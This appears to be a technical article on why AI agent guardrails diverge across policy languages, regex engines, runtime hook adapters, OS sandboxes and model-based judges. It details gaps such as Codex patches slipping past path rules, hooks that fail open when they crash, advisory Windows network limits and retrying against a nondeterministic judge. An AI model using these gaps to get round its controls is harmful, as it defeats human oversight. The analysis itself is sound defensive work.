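A rule can also fail when all the data is present, for example if it calls a function to decode a login token and the token is malformed. By default, when a built-in function fails in Rego, it returns undefined and evaluation continues. This is usually harmless in a permit, because the permit does not apply if OPA cannot decode the token. But if a prohibition depends on the token's contents, the same failure keeps the prohibition from applying.

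OPA's documentation describes two rules that deny access and return a message containing the user's name. They behave differently when the request has no user name. One rule inserts the name with a newer notation that writes "<undefined>" when a value is missing, so it still denies the request. The other uses an older formatting function, `sprintf`, which fails if any of its inputs is undefined. That rule returns nothing and so does not deny the request, even though the user's name has no bearing on whether to deny access. A mistake in the wording of an error message can therefore stop a rule from denying access, which is why OPA recommends the newer notation.

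Rego lets an author define a default result for a function, but the default does not apply when an argument is undefined. OPA evaluates the arguments before it calls the function, so an undefined argument stops the evaluation first.

OPA also has a strict mode, in which an error in a built-in function halts the evaluation. It is available through OPA's web interface, command line and Go library, but not when OPA compiles a policy to WebAssembly, a format for running the policy inside other programs. If a team tests its policy in strict mode on the command line and then deploys it as WebAssembly, a malformed token that stopped evaluation in testing may pass through in production without raising an error.

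### Comparing numbers, text and lists

Suppose a rule forbids payments above 1,000, and a request gives the amount as the text "5000" instead of a number. JavaScript converts the text to a number, so the rule applies. Python raises an error when comparing text with a number. Cedar also treats this as a type error but skips the rule, so a broad permit would let the payment through. Cedar's validator can catch a mismatch between a policy and its schema, but here the mistake is in the request.

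JavaScript's ordinary numbers cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), so a JavaScript guardrail may treat two neighboring account numbers in that range as equal and apply a rule about one account to the other. A Python guardrail would distinguish the two accounts because Python represents both integers exactly.

When a rule compares text, the result depends mainly on which differences count. A person would probably regard "Secret" and "secret" as the same label, but they don't match in an exact comparison. Cedar's documentation advises developers to normalize data (put it into one standard form) before they call the engine. Because each application has to do this itself, two teams with the same engine and policy can get different decisions if only one of them converts labels to lower case.

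In Python, the "in" operator searches a dictionary's keys, but in Rego it searches the values of the equivalent object. If a system stores roles as keys, with "admin" set to true, a test for "admin" succeeds in Python and fails in Rego, with no error message in either language. When OPA returns a result as JSON, it also converts numeric keys to text and sets to lists. A calling program that looks up port 80 as a number may then find nothing.

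Rules about lists are easy to get wrong because "every item" and "at least one item" can look similar in code. OPA's documentation warns about a faulty attempt to check that no application is named "bitcoin-miner". The rule requires an application's name to differ from "bitcoin-miner", but Rego treats this condition as met if any one application has a different name, so the check passes even if a miner is also running.

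Chernov found a related problem with a library of policies for Gatekeeper, the tool that applies OPA to Kubernetes. Some of the policies deny a request if any container (a packaged program) has special privileges and is not on a list of exemptions. Both conditions must be true of the same container. If one container is privileged but exempt, and another is neither privileged nor exempt, the policy should allow the request. An engine that tests the conditions separately will deny it, because each condition is true of some container. Chernov's prototype initially could not tie an exemption to an individual container, and its first run matched the library's expected decisions in 37 of 42 cases. All five mismatches involved exemptions. After Chernov added conditions on individual items, the prototype matched all 42.

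### Regular expressions

A *regular expression*, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as all file names ending in ".key". Guardrails often use regexes to recognize dangerous commands or protected paths. Developers can copy a regex from one programming language into another, and it will usually run unchanged, but it may not match the same text.

The main measurement of this problem comes from *Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (Davis, Michael and colleagues, 2019). The researchers first surveyed 158 professional developers, of whom 94 percent said they reused regexes and 47 percent did not consider the programming language when designing one. They then collected 537,806 regexes from 193,524 software projects in JavaScript, Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Go, Perl and Rust. They used five programs to generate test strings, with a median of 2,410 per pattern,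 and ran every pattern on its strings in each language that accepted it.

About 76 percent of the patterns were valid in all eight languages. But 15.4 percent behaved differently in at least two languages on at least one string:

- For 8.1 percent of patterns, languages disagreed on whether the string matched at all.
- For 4.2 percent, they agreed that there was a match but not on which part of the string it covered.
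- For 7.5 percent, they agreed on the match but divided it differently into *capture groups*, the parts that a program can extract separately.

Some patterns fall into more than one group. A disagreement about whether a pattern matches can directly change a guardrail's decision. The other disagreements matter when a rule extracts part of the text, such as the host name in a web address, and compares it with a list.

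If a guardrail's patterns resembled those in the study and behaved independently, a set of 20 patterns used in all eight languages would have a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.081)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

of including at least one on which two languages disagree about a match. The figure would be lower for most pairs of languages. It also says little about ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose strings that would exercise each pattern thoroughly. An attacker would choose strings in much the same spirit, though.

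Some of the causes are basic. One notation marks the beginning and end of the text in most of the eight languages, but JavaScript treats it as ordinary letters, so a prohibition that uses it will almost never apply there. The researchers found 31 JavaScript packages containing this notation, presumably by mistake. The caret marks the start of the whole input in seven of the languages but the start of any line in Ruby, so a check on how a command begins may accept a match on a later line in Ruby. More than half of the unusual behaviors were missing from the languages' documentation, and the researchers concluded that developers could learn about them only by testing.

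About 10 percent of the patterns also had different worst-case performance in different languages. In Go and Rust, matching time grows in proportion to the length of the text. In JavaScript, Java, Python and Ruby, some patterns can take exponentially long. PHP and Perl count the steps and raise an error if there are too many. The same check may therefore finish in one guardrail, hang in another and fail in a third, so the decision can depend on how each guardrail handles timeouts and errors.

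These results are partly out of date, because the tests used Python 3.5, Java 8 and other old versions, and some of the differences were bugs that the researchers reported. The underlying cause remains. Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026), in *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, reviewed 22 regex engines and found that there is still no common specification. They did not repeat the 2019 measurement, but they used a language model to sort bug reports for 11 of the engines and counted 1,007 real bugs, 82 percent of them reported by users. Of the 1,007 bugs, 355 were semantic, which mostly meant that the engine returned a wrong match. Two guardrails that use different versions of the same regex library may therefore disagree too.

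Several differences between regex engines are part of the languages' design. Go and Rust do not support lookarounds, which test the neighboring text without including it in the match, as *Formal Verification for JavaScript Regular Expressions* (2025) notes. They also lack backreferences, which require the text to repeat something that an earlier part of the pattern matched. A pattern that uses either feature will not compile in those languages, so the guardrail needs a policy for rules it cannot load. According to *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026), languages that do have backreferences differ in how they handle one when the earlier part matched nothing. The match fails in Python, Java and .NET, but JavaScript treats the missing text as empty and continues.

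Teams can avoid much of this drift by limiting the regexes in shared policies to simple patterns that all their languages treat alike. Where possible, they can use plain comparisons instead, such as in a rule that protects one folder.

### Functions that the host has to supply

Compiling one policy for every runtime may not remove all of these differences. OPA can compile Rego into WebAssembly (Wasm), a binary format that runs inside a host program written in JavaScript or another language, so the host can evaluate the policy without a separate OPA server. Open Policy Agent's *What is WebAssembly (Wasm)?* describes the core language as fully supported but some built-in functions as left to the host. Its example is `http.send`, which makes a web request and which OPA will probably never support natively in Wasm.

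When a compiled policy needs such a function, it calls back to the host:

1. The host loads the policy and asks it for a list of the outside functions it may need. Each function has a number.
2. During evaluation, the policy calls the host with the number and the arguments.
3. The host runs its own version of the function and returns the result.
4. The policy continues with that result.

Two hosts can therefore run the same compiled policy with different code behind `http.send`. One might follow redirects and wait 30 seconds for a response, while the other gives up after two seconds. A host may also lack the function entirely. SUSE's *Builtin support*, part of the documentation for a product that checks changes to Kubernetes systems, says the product does not yet provide some of the functions. SUSE expects the available ones to be enough for most policies, based on the public policies it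 has seen. A well-designed host would compare the policy's list of required functions with its own at start-up and reject any policy it cannot fully support.

The connecting code can introduce other mistakes. If the host doesn't pass in the request, every reference to it becomes undefined, and the version of the secret-files policy with a separate `forbidden` rule will allow everything. An undefined decision comes back as an empty list, so the host has to check for that before it reads a result. Testing the policy on OPA's own command line would not reveal these mistakes, because they are in the host.

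### Translating whole policies

Chernov's study gives some idea of how many real policies can be translated into a different rule language. In the prototype's original language, a rule could only compare one field with one fixed value. This covered only 3 of the 49 policies in the Gatekeeper library, because 45 of them apply conditions to lists. After Chernov added rules about "any" or "all" items in a list, the language covered 28. The remaining 21 needed counting, arithmetic or general regular expressions.

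Cedar's conditions were harder to express. Chernov judged that the extended language could express 8 of the 35 conditions in Cedar's example policies, or 23 percent. The main obstacle, which affected 24 of the 35, was that Cedar policies often compare two things in the request, such as the user and the document's owner, while the prototype could compare a field only with a constant.

Cedar's examples come without expected decisions, so Chernov got them from Cedar's own command-line tool. The test of a streaming service example covered all 81 combinations of user, action and resource. The prototype, which could by then deny by default, agreed with Cedar on 78 requests, including all 71 that Cedar denied. It wrongly denied three of the ten that Cedar allowed, because they depended on time limits that Chernov could not express.

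A program that denied everything would have agreed on 71 of the 81 requests, or 88 percent, so the seven correct "allow" decisions are more informative. None of the three errors was unsafe, which is reassuring, but this is partly because leaving out a permit makes a policy stricter. If the rule language had been unable to express a prohibition, the errors could have allowed requests that should have been denied. The test covers one small example, and Chernov wrote the translations, so it shows how such failures happen more than how often.

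In a larger study, Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 projects, of which 53 used Cedar, 75 used OpenFGA and 100 used Rego. The OpenFGA engine derives access from relationships, such as who owns a document or belongs to a team. For each project, a language model wrote a policy from the code, comments and documentation. A different model used the same material to write test requests with expected decisions. The policies returned the expected decision in 98.2 to 99.6 percent of tests for OpenFGA, 82.0 to 86.5 percent for Cedar and 76.3 to 80.2 percent for Rego.

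These figures can't reliably rank the languages, because each project used only one of them and nobody translated the same policy into all three. The projects also differed in difficulty. About 82 percent of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of those for Cedar and Rego depended on six or more. Human reviewers also found errors in the tests, judging 91.5 to 96.9 percent of a sample of 390 correct, depending on the language.

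In one document-management project from the study, the developers had written 11 Cedar statements. One model expressed nearly the same policy in 10 statements, and another did so in 6 by combining several conditions into one rule. Two models also produced differently organized Rego policies from the same evidence. Reading two policies side by side is therefore a poor test of whether they mean the same thing, and running both on the same requests is a better one.

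Testing two policies on the same requests requires them to use the same names. Mostofa and colleagues could compare the models' policies directly with the developers' only in Cedar, where the schema fixes the names of users, actions and attributes. In the 20 Cedar projects where the developers' policies were fully valid, the models' policies agreed with them on 83.9 to 86.5 percent of 1,450 requests. In OpenFGA and Rego, the models' and developers' policies often had different names for the same things, so a request written for one could use names that the other didn't define.

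## When agent runtimes describe the same action differently

A policy engine evaluates only the description of an action that the runtime and the adapter pass to it. When an agent in Claude Code writes a file, the event has separate fields for the file's path and its content, as an example in Anthropic's documentation shows. Codex passes the whole edit as a single string, in the field that otherwise holds a shell command, according to OpenAI's hooks documentation of May 2026. Two teams can therefore load the same rules into the same engine and still enforce different policies.

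Let a be an action, r₁(a) and r₂(a) the events that two runtimes emit for it, A₁ and A₂ their adapters, and E the shared engine. The two decisions are

E(A₁(r₁(a))) and E(A₂(r₂(a))).

E's decisions are sure to match if the two translations have the same values in every field that a rule reads. If one translation lacks a field, or gives it another name or type, E may return a different decision even though E has not changed. Some actions produce no event. In May 2026, for example, Codex's hooks did not cover web searches or some kinds of shell call, and no adapter can supply those missing events.

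### What an adapter keeps

CATP, Zhou's system for Claude Code and Codex, shows the problem in detail because Zhou tested the adapters separately from the engine. The common form keeps the tool's name, its input, and whether the event came before or after execution, but CATP leaves the raw event out of its record because that event may contain irrelevant data or secrets.

Zhou's adapters keep each runtime's own tool names so that the policy and the log refer to what the runtime offered. This makes the log more faithful but the policy less portable, since a rule for Claude Code's Write tool won't match an edit in Codex, where the tool has another name. An adapter could map both names to a common "edit file", but its author would have to decide which tools count as the same, and the rule would miss any tool the author left out of the mapping.

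### Nine events, two runtimes

Zhou wrote nine kinds of event by hand and fed each to CATP's hook twice, once in each runtime's format. Before running the tests, Zhou predicted all 18 outcomes from the source code of the adapters and the engine. "Block" in the table means a rule denied the call. "Reject" means the adapter could not accept the event, so the hook failed closed.

| Synthetic event | Claude Code | Codex |
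|---|---|---|
| Harmless shell command | Allow | Allow |
| Destructive command, as text | Block | Block |
| Destructive command, as a list of arguments | Allow | Block |
| File write to an ordinary path | Allow | Allow |
| File write into a protected folder | Block | Allow |
| Missing tool input | Reject | Reject |
| Empty tool name | Reject | Reject |
| Tool input of the wrong type | Reject | Reject |
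| Event name that contradicts the phase | Allow | Reject |

Three of the nine rows differ, but all 18 predictions were correct, so the differences aren't random bugs. Anyone who reads the code for both adapters and the engine can predict them, though people who write policies rarely read that code.

The list-of-arguments row differs because the Codex adapter joins the list into a line of text, which the rule against destructive commands matches. The Claude Code adapter passes the list through unchanged, and the rule does not match it because it checks only text. Zhou calls this gap latent because Claude Code sends shell commands as text in practice. The gap would affect real commands if a later version of Claude Code started sending lists, even if the guardrail stayed the same.

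The event-name row shows that the Codex adapter compares the event's name with the phase in which the hook is running, while the Claude Code adapter ignores the name.

Claude Code's adapter is looser in two of the three rows and Codex's is looser in the third, so a team couldn't get the safer behavior in all three by choosing one runtime over the other.

### A path in one runtime, a patch in the other

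The protected-folder row matters most in practice because it involves how each agent normally edits files. For example, a policy might forbid writing to a folder called `secrets`.

1. In Claude Code, the agent calls the Write tool, and the event has a field named `file_path`.
2. The adapter copies the field into the common form.
3. The engine compares the path with its list of forbidden folders and denies the call.

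In Codex, the same rule and the same engine give the opposite result:

1. The agent calls `apply_patch`, whose input is a *patch*, a text that describes changes to one or more files.
2. The adapter passes on the patch as one opaque piece of text, with no path field.
3. The engine looks for a path, finds none, and concludes that the rule does not apply.
4. No other rule matches, so CATP allows the call.

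This case resembles the unlabeled file in the previous section, except that here the information is present. The patch has to name the file it changes, but the rule can't read the name there. Failing closed doesn't help either, because CATP blocks malformed events and this event is valid. Zhou explicitly excludes valid events that match no rule from CATP's fail-closed guarantee.

Each obvious repair has a drawback. The engine could deny every edit that has no path, but that would stop Codex from editing files through patches. A rule could search the patch for the folder's name, but it would also block an edit to a harmless file that mentions the folder. Parsing the patch in the adapter and extracting the paths seems the best of the three options, but a patch can touch several files, so the path field would have to become a list and the rule would have to check every item. The adapter would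 also contain a second parser for Codex's patch format, and both parsers would have to interpret patches the same way.

Even in Claude Code, the rule compares file names, not locations. CATP does not resolve symbolic links, which are file names that point elsewhere on the disk.

### Lost argument boundaries

The Codex adapter's joining of arguments blocked a destructive command in the test above, but it also discards the boundaries between them. A program receives its arguments as a list, and those boundaries can change what the program does. Zhou gave the adapter two calls to `printf`, a program that prints text. One call passed "a b" as a single argument, and the other passed "a" and "b" separately. Run directly, the first prints "a b" and the second prints "ab". The adapter joined each list with spaces and produced the same text for both.

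CATP then hashes the translated action for its log. Since the two translations are identical, so are the hashes. In symbols, if A is the adapter, H the hash function, and r₁ and r₂ the two events, then

A(r₁) = A(r₂) implies E(A(r₁)) = E(A(r₂)) and H(A(r₁)) = H(A(r₂)).

Because the adapter joins both calls into the same text, no engine behind it can enforce a policy that allows one call and denies the other. Any hash function, however strong, correctly returns the same hash for both. A signature can show an auditor that nobody altered the record of the joined text, but not which of the two calls the agent made.

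Zhou also found a problem that a later check could repair. CATP issues signed receipts so that an auditor can verify a decision afterwards. In a test with 13 cases, the verifier wrongly accepted five receipts whose signatures were valid but whose contents contradicted the log entry they referred to, for example by naming a different tool or decision. (Zhou signed these with a research key, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could forge a receipt.) After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier handled all 13 cases correctly. This fix worked because the verifier had both the receipt and the log entry to compare. A similar check can't recover the argument boundaries, because the record no longer contains them, and the corrected release of CATP still loses them.

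The fix has to happen before hashing. An adapter could keep the list as a list, or write it as text that a program can convert back. Rules that match text would then need a version for lists, or they would miss lists, as the Claude Code adapter's rules did.

Zhou's study shows that a complete, correctly signed record can describe two different actions, which limits what such records prove. The `printf` calls were synthetic, and the study does not demonstrate an exploit or show that a current version of Codex can send such a list to the adapter.

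### Tests in the real runtimes

Synthetic events can't show whether a runtime calls the hook or follows its decision, so Zhou also ran the real Claude Code and Codex programs. A local stand-in for the model returned a fixed tool call, but the hook and the effects on the disk were real. Zhou ran eight tests, one for each combination of runtime, kind of action (shell or file) and decision (allow or deny). Each test had to pass eight checks, including whether the target file existed at the end. All eight tests passed, with the file present after every allowed action and absent after every denied one.

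These results show that both runtimes can enforce a denial from one shared engine. The tests used single scripted calls in one version of each product, so they don't show that every route to an action passes through the hook. The check added a median of about 85 milliseconds to each call.

Zhou's tests also found some differences that the synthetic events had missed. Codex reported file edits under the tool name "Bash", because this build ran patches through its shell tool. OpenAI's documentation from four months earlier calls the tool `apply_patch`, so a rule based on it would not have matched these edits. *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) dates hook support for `apply_patch` and outside tools to version 0.124, in April 2026. Before that version, hooks did not recognize patches as a separate tool. A correct adapter may therefore become incorrect within months as the runtime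 changes.

Another difference was in how the runtime read the hook's reply. Codex reads the output while the hook is running. Zhou at first used a logging wrapper that passed the output on only after the hook had finished, so Codex missed the reply and did not carry out the engine's correct denial.

### Translating the decision back

An adapter has to translate in both directions, and the return trip has its own dialects. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, a tool that checks shell commands before they run, puts one decision core behind adapters for ten agent products. Its documentation lists what each adapter has to handle. Four of them show the range:

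| Runtime | Field with the command | How the hook refuses | If the hook itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | `tool_input.command` | A JSON reply with a deny decision | The call proceeds |
| Antigravity | `toolCall.args.CommandLine` | A JSON reply with a deny decision | A missing script does not stop the session |
| Grok Build | `toolInput.command` | A deny decision | A missing script blocked the call in a test |
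| Junie | `tool_input.command` | Exit code 2 | Other error codes only produce a warning |

Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, sends events in the same format as Claude Code's, so Magpie's default adapter would accept them and evaluate the rules correctly. But the adapter would then send the refusal in Claude Code's format, which Junie ignores, so the command would run. A test that checked only the engine's decision would record a correct denial. Magpie therefore requires users to select the Junie adapter explicitly.

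Besides using different formats, runtimes can start hooks in different folders. Antigravity starts a hook in the folder that holds the hook's settings, not in the folder where the agent is working. A rule that uses Git (the standard tool for tracking changes to code) to check the current project would check the wrong folder, so the adapter has to read the agent's working folder from the event.

The last column of the table also shows that one engine with one set of rules can fail closed in some products and open in others. CATP denies the call when it notices an error. If its process crashes or times out in Codex, it can't return a denial, and according to Apache Magpie, Codex then goes ahead with the call. Goose, another agent, can be set to block the call when a hook crashes, and Magpie sets it that way. In Grok Build, the missing script blocked the call only because the failed start returned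 exit code 2, which Grok treats as a refusal.

Magpie's documentation describes the decisions as identical in every product because all the adapters call the same core. That is a reasonable inference for shell commands that reach the core with the right context, but it doesn't extend to other tools. The Antigravity hook, for instance, covers only shell commands, and users need separate rules for files, the browser and outside tools.

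### Denial before and after an action

Even a correctly formatted refusal may come after the action has run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes a *pre-action denial*, which prevents the action from running, from a *post-action denial*, which lets it run and withholds the result from the agent. If the action can't be undone, only a pre-action denial enforces the rule.

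How much a post-action denial can protect depends on the action. If a policy forbids an agent to read a customer list, the denial can still keep the list from the model, which may be most of what the policy's author wanted. If the policy forbids deleting the list, the denial comes too late to save it. If the agent sends a request to a website, withholding the reply doesn't take back what the agent sent. OpenAI warns in its documentation that Codex hooks that run after a tool cannot undo the tool's effects.

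Hooks that run after an action may also miss it. In one of Zhou's tests, Codex made a permitted file edit but never emitted the event that should follow it. CATP had checked the edit beforehand, so the missing event did no harm, but a guardrail that relied on that event would not have detected the edit.

This makes two implementations harder to compare. If both return "deny" for a request, the request falls outside the disagreement set, even though one implementation stopped the deletion and the other only hid the confirmation message. A useful comparison has to record when each decision took effect or, better, check the state of the file afterwards, as Zhou did.

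### One evaluator and a list of gaps

Bhardwaj and colleagues mainly study how often teams of agents fail together, but their software library, AgentAssert, also enforces rules. A single component evaluates the policy, providing a decision before an action and a report after it. A thin adapter for each agent framework translates a refusal into that framework's convention. In one framework the adapter returns "false", in another it raises an error, and in a third it doesn't call the next step.

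What a rule can refer to still depends on where the library intercepts the action. The paper describes three positions:

- A hook inside the framework sees the parsed call, the identity of the agent and the framework's state, but needs an adapter for each framework.
- A program between the agent and its tools sees every call and result as a structured message, whichever framework is in use. It cannot see reasoning that never leads to a tool call.
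- A proxy between the agent and the model's provider has to reconstruct the action from network traffic. If several agents share a process, it can't tell which of them acted without further information.

A rule that only the billing agent may issue refunds would therefore be easy to enforce in the first position but unworkable in the third unless someone supplied the missing identity.

Bhardwaj and colleagues claim that a contract (their term for a set of rules) gives the same verdict "on the same state" wherever the library applies it. Keeping the state the same is the hard part. In an earlier version of the library, one adapter stored data in nested groups, while another used flat names such as `output.pii_detected`, which records whether the output contains personal information. A rule that used the flat name worked correctly during enforcement, but during measurement the library couldn't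 find the name and treated the rule's condition as false without showing an error. The same contract therefore produced two compliance rates. The library now converts every adapter's data to flat names before evaluation.

That repair removes differences in how adapters arrange the data, but it can't supply a field that a host never sends. The library instead documents this limit in a *capability matrix*, a table that records whether enforcement is possible on each host. Bhardwaj and colleagues regard the negative entries as the point of the table, since users who assume uniform coverage will deploy the library on hosts where its guarantee doesn't hold. The argument is convincing, but the paper doesn't test how well the adapters agree. Its six experiments cover agent reliability and the statistics used to certify it.

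The open-source library agentseam publishes a matrix of this kind. It covers 27 coding agents and 13 events, such as the moment before a tool runs, for a total of 351 combinations.

| Grade | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | The agent blocks the action, even if the hook crashes | 0 |
| Enforceable | It blocks, and users can make it fail closed | 2 |
| Best-effort | It blocks, but a crashed hook allows the action | 46 |
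| Detect | The hook can only observe the action afterwards | 74 |
| None | The library has nothing to attach to | 229 |

The total for "none" overstates the problem. It includes agents that the library has no adapter for yet, among them OpenCode, whose hook Magpie already uses. It also includes events, such as the start of a session, that a policy wouldn't often need to block. The figures for the moment before a tool runs are more useful. At that point, one agent (Cursor) is enforceable, 16 are best-effort and ten have no grade above "none".

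The zero in the top row also partly reflects the project's cautious grading. The project doesn't give its top grade to a row based only on a vendor's documentation, and only four of the 17 agents with a usable hook have had even a partial live test. Of the other 13, twelve are graded from documentation or a third party's installation, and one from the vendor's source code. The matrix is therefore a better guide to what vendors promise than to what their products do.

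Some rules have no equivalent in another product. Visual Studio Code's Copilot stores terminal permissions as a list of commands to approve automatically. A user can remove a command from the list, but a person can still approve it, so the list cannot prohibit a command. When agentseam translates a prohibition for this agent, it returns the rule untranslated with an explanation and reports an error. This is much better than writing a setting that only looks like a prohibition. When a decision requires human approval but the agent has no approval prompt at that point, agentseam blocks the action, as Copilot's cloud version does.

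### The same limits on three operating systems

The protected-folder problem would disappear if the check happened when the file changes on disk, because the operating system has the path at that point, whether the agent used a patch, a Write tool or a shell command. Codex has such a check in its *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it runs commands. By default, a command can read files almost anywhere but write only in the project's folder and other approved places, and it has no internet access. The same limits apply to any program the command starts.

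The drawback is that an operating system can track files and connections but has little information about their purpose. It can stop a program from writing to a folder but can't distinguish a polite email from one that leaks a password, so a sandbox complements the policy engine but doesn't replace it.

Codex offers the same modes on every system, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* (as of June 2026) explains that the enforcement underneath is different.

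| System | Mechanism | Before first use |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt, which Apple builds into the system | Nothing |
| Linux, and Linux inside Windows (WSL2) | bubblewrap, a separate program | Install bubblewrap |
| Windows | OpenAI's own combination of user accounts, restricted permissions and firewall rules | Setup with administrator rights |

On Linux, the protection depends on what is installed. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses its own helper, which needs a feature that some Linux distributions restrict. Codex displays a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't use the feature. Two Linux machines with the same Codex settings can therefore differ in how, and perhaps whether, they enforce those settings. The mechanism has also changed. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex then used two Linux kernel features,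 Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access.

Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025. At that time, Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Windows users had to choose between approving nearly every command and giving Codex full access. The team's first prototype avoided asking for administrator rights, and it handled files and the network very differently.

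For files, the prototype created a special identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to write in the project's folder. Windows then allowed a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a short list attached to the command had permission. That list included the sandbox's identity. The prototype also denied this identity access to a few sensitive subfolders, such as the one that holds Codex's settings, and Windows enforced those denials too.

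The network limit on Windows was only advisory. The prototype changed settings that well-behaved programs check before connecting, so their connections failed, but a program that ignored the settings could still reach the internet. Wiesen notes that harmless software would bypass the limit by accident and that it would never have stopped hostile code. A "no internet access" policy would have been firmly enforced on macOS, but on Windows it would have depended on programs respecting the settings.

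Windows Firewall couldn't close the gap because the sandboxed commands ran under the user's own account, so no rule could apply to them alone. The current design therefore runs them under separate accounts, and the firewall blocks network access for one of these accounts. Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights.

The separate accounts bring the network guarantee close to that of the other systems, but they also change which files the agent can read. A Windows account normally can't read another user's personal folder, so Codex has to grant the sandbox accounts access to the folders they are likely to need. Wiesen describes the list of folders as best-effort, and Codex grants the access in the background after setup. Some reads that succeed on a Mac may therefore fail on Windows. This errs on the safe side, but a user whose agent can't read ordinary files may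 be tempted to switch the sandbox off.

Changing the limits is also harder on Windows. On macOS, Codex can generate a new Seatbelt profile whenever the limits change. On Windows, the limits are permissions attached to the user's files, and rewriting them can take a long time in a large project.

Claude Code also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but its sandbox has a different boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox restricts shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If an administrator forbids reading a file only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't open it, but the built-in Read tool still can. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program to put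 everything behind one boundary.

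## When one of the enforcers is a language model

Some guardrails ask a language model to judge each action instead of evaluating coded rules. Google Cloud offers one called semantic governance policies. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, for example one against automatically processing refunds above $75. According to Google Cloud, a model interprets the English text for every tool call the agent proposes, and the engine does not translate the rule into a policy language.

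With Cedar or OPA, a team can identify the implementation by its version number. A model-based guardrail consists of the model, its settings, the prompt around the policy and the code that extracts a decision from the reply. Changing any of these can change decisions while the policy text stays the same. Even if nothing changes, the model may answer the same request differently on two occasions. If it allows a request with probability q, and the runs are independent, two runs disagree with probability

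2q(1 − q).

At q = 0.9 this is 18 percent, so the guardrail can disagree with itself.

### How Google's product handles a tool call

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts the response and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The policy engine's own model receives the user's prompt, the rules, the list of tools, the conversation so far and the proposed call.
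4. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
5. If either check fails, the engine removes the call from the response and substitutes a denial message, so the tool never runs.

Administrators can turn off the check against the user's request, or run the engine in a trial mode that logs verdicts without blocking anything. The sample setup in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* fails closed. Google presents the product as an addition to ordinary access controls.

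One of Google Cloud's examples is a rule against starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The engine denies the call when the conversation contains no approval and allows it after the user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget. A coded engine would need a field for the approval, whereas the model can find it in the conversation. But the only evidence of approval is the user's statement. Another implementation might require confirmation from the manager and deny the same call, and the rule doesn't specify whether that confirmation is needed.

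### How much the answers vary

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) sent 50 authorization requests to a model 20 times each. The model gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 32 percent of the requests. Occasional deviations are enough to produce a figure this low, since a model that departs from its usual answer in one run out of 20 would be unanimous over 20 runs only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Still, an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden call may eventually get it through.

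Developers can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with five models that judged records of agents' behavior against a written safety policy. Pairs of identical runs still produced different verdicts in 0.7 to 6.8 percent of cases. The rate for the most capable of the five, GPT-5.6-sol, was 6.3 percent.

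Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed up to 9.1 percent more verdicts than repetition alone. GPT-5.6-sol showed no such extra changes, but for some of the other models, rearranging a policy document also changes what the guardrail allows. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the models did respond to the policy's content.

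Replacing the model makes a larger difference. Pairs of the smaller models agreed on 63 to 88 percent of identical cases. Even a minor update can matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied models that score research proposals. When Mistral-Small was updated from version 3.1 to 3.2 with the prompts unchanged, the new version gave the same score to 93 percent of proposals, and 59 percent of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a sensible rationale in a log is poor evidence that the verdict is sound.

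A newer model isn't reliably stricter either. In the same study, an update to Qwen made its scores more lenient. Scoring proposals is a different task from guarding tool calls, and Mistral's collapse did not recur when the same two versions reviewed code. The lesson is to retest after every model change, on the task the model will perform. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on known examples.

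### The same operation with and without permission

A model can look accurate if it has merely learned which actions are usually dangerous. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that such a model would fail. Each of its 50 scenarios fixes the policy and the whole operation, including amounts and recipients, and varies only the evidence of authorization. For example, a refund may be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden after someone withdraws it. The policy permits the operation in two of a scenario's four contexts and forbids it in the other two, so a guardrail that gives the same answer in all four is wrong half the time.

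The researchers drafted the scenarios with AI assistance. Three security experts then labeled the 200 contexts independently, agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. The test set contained 40 scenarios with 160 inputs in total. If a guardrail answered "allow", a program ran the operation in a local environment and checked the result, such as an account balance. An answer the program could not parse blocked the operation. The researchers counted these answers separately from denials but kept them in every total.

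| Guardrail | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | Permitted requests blocked (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning before it answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 |

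The column of blocked requests also counts requests that failed because there was no usable answer. Qwen3Guard, included as a control, is a content filter that applies its own fixed categories instead of the policy. NeMo ran on Qwen3.5-9B with a different prompt and allowed more than twice as many forbidden requests as Qwen3.5-9B did in its own row.

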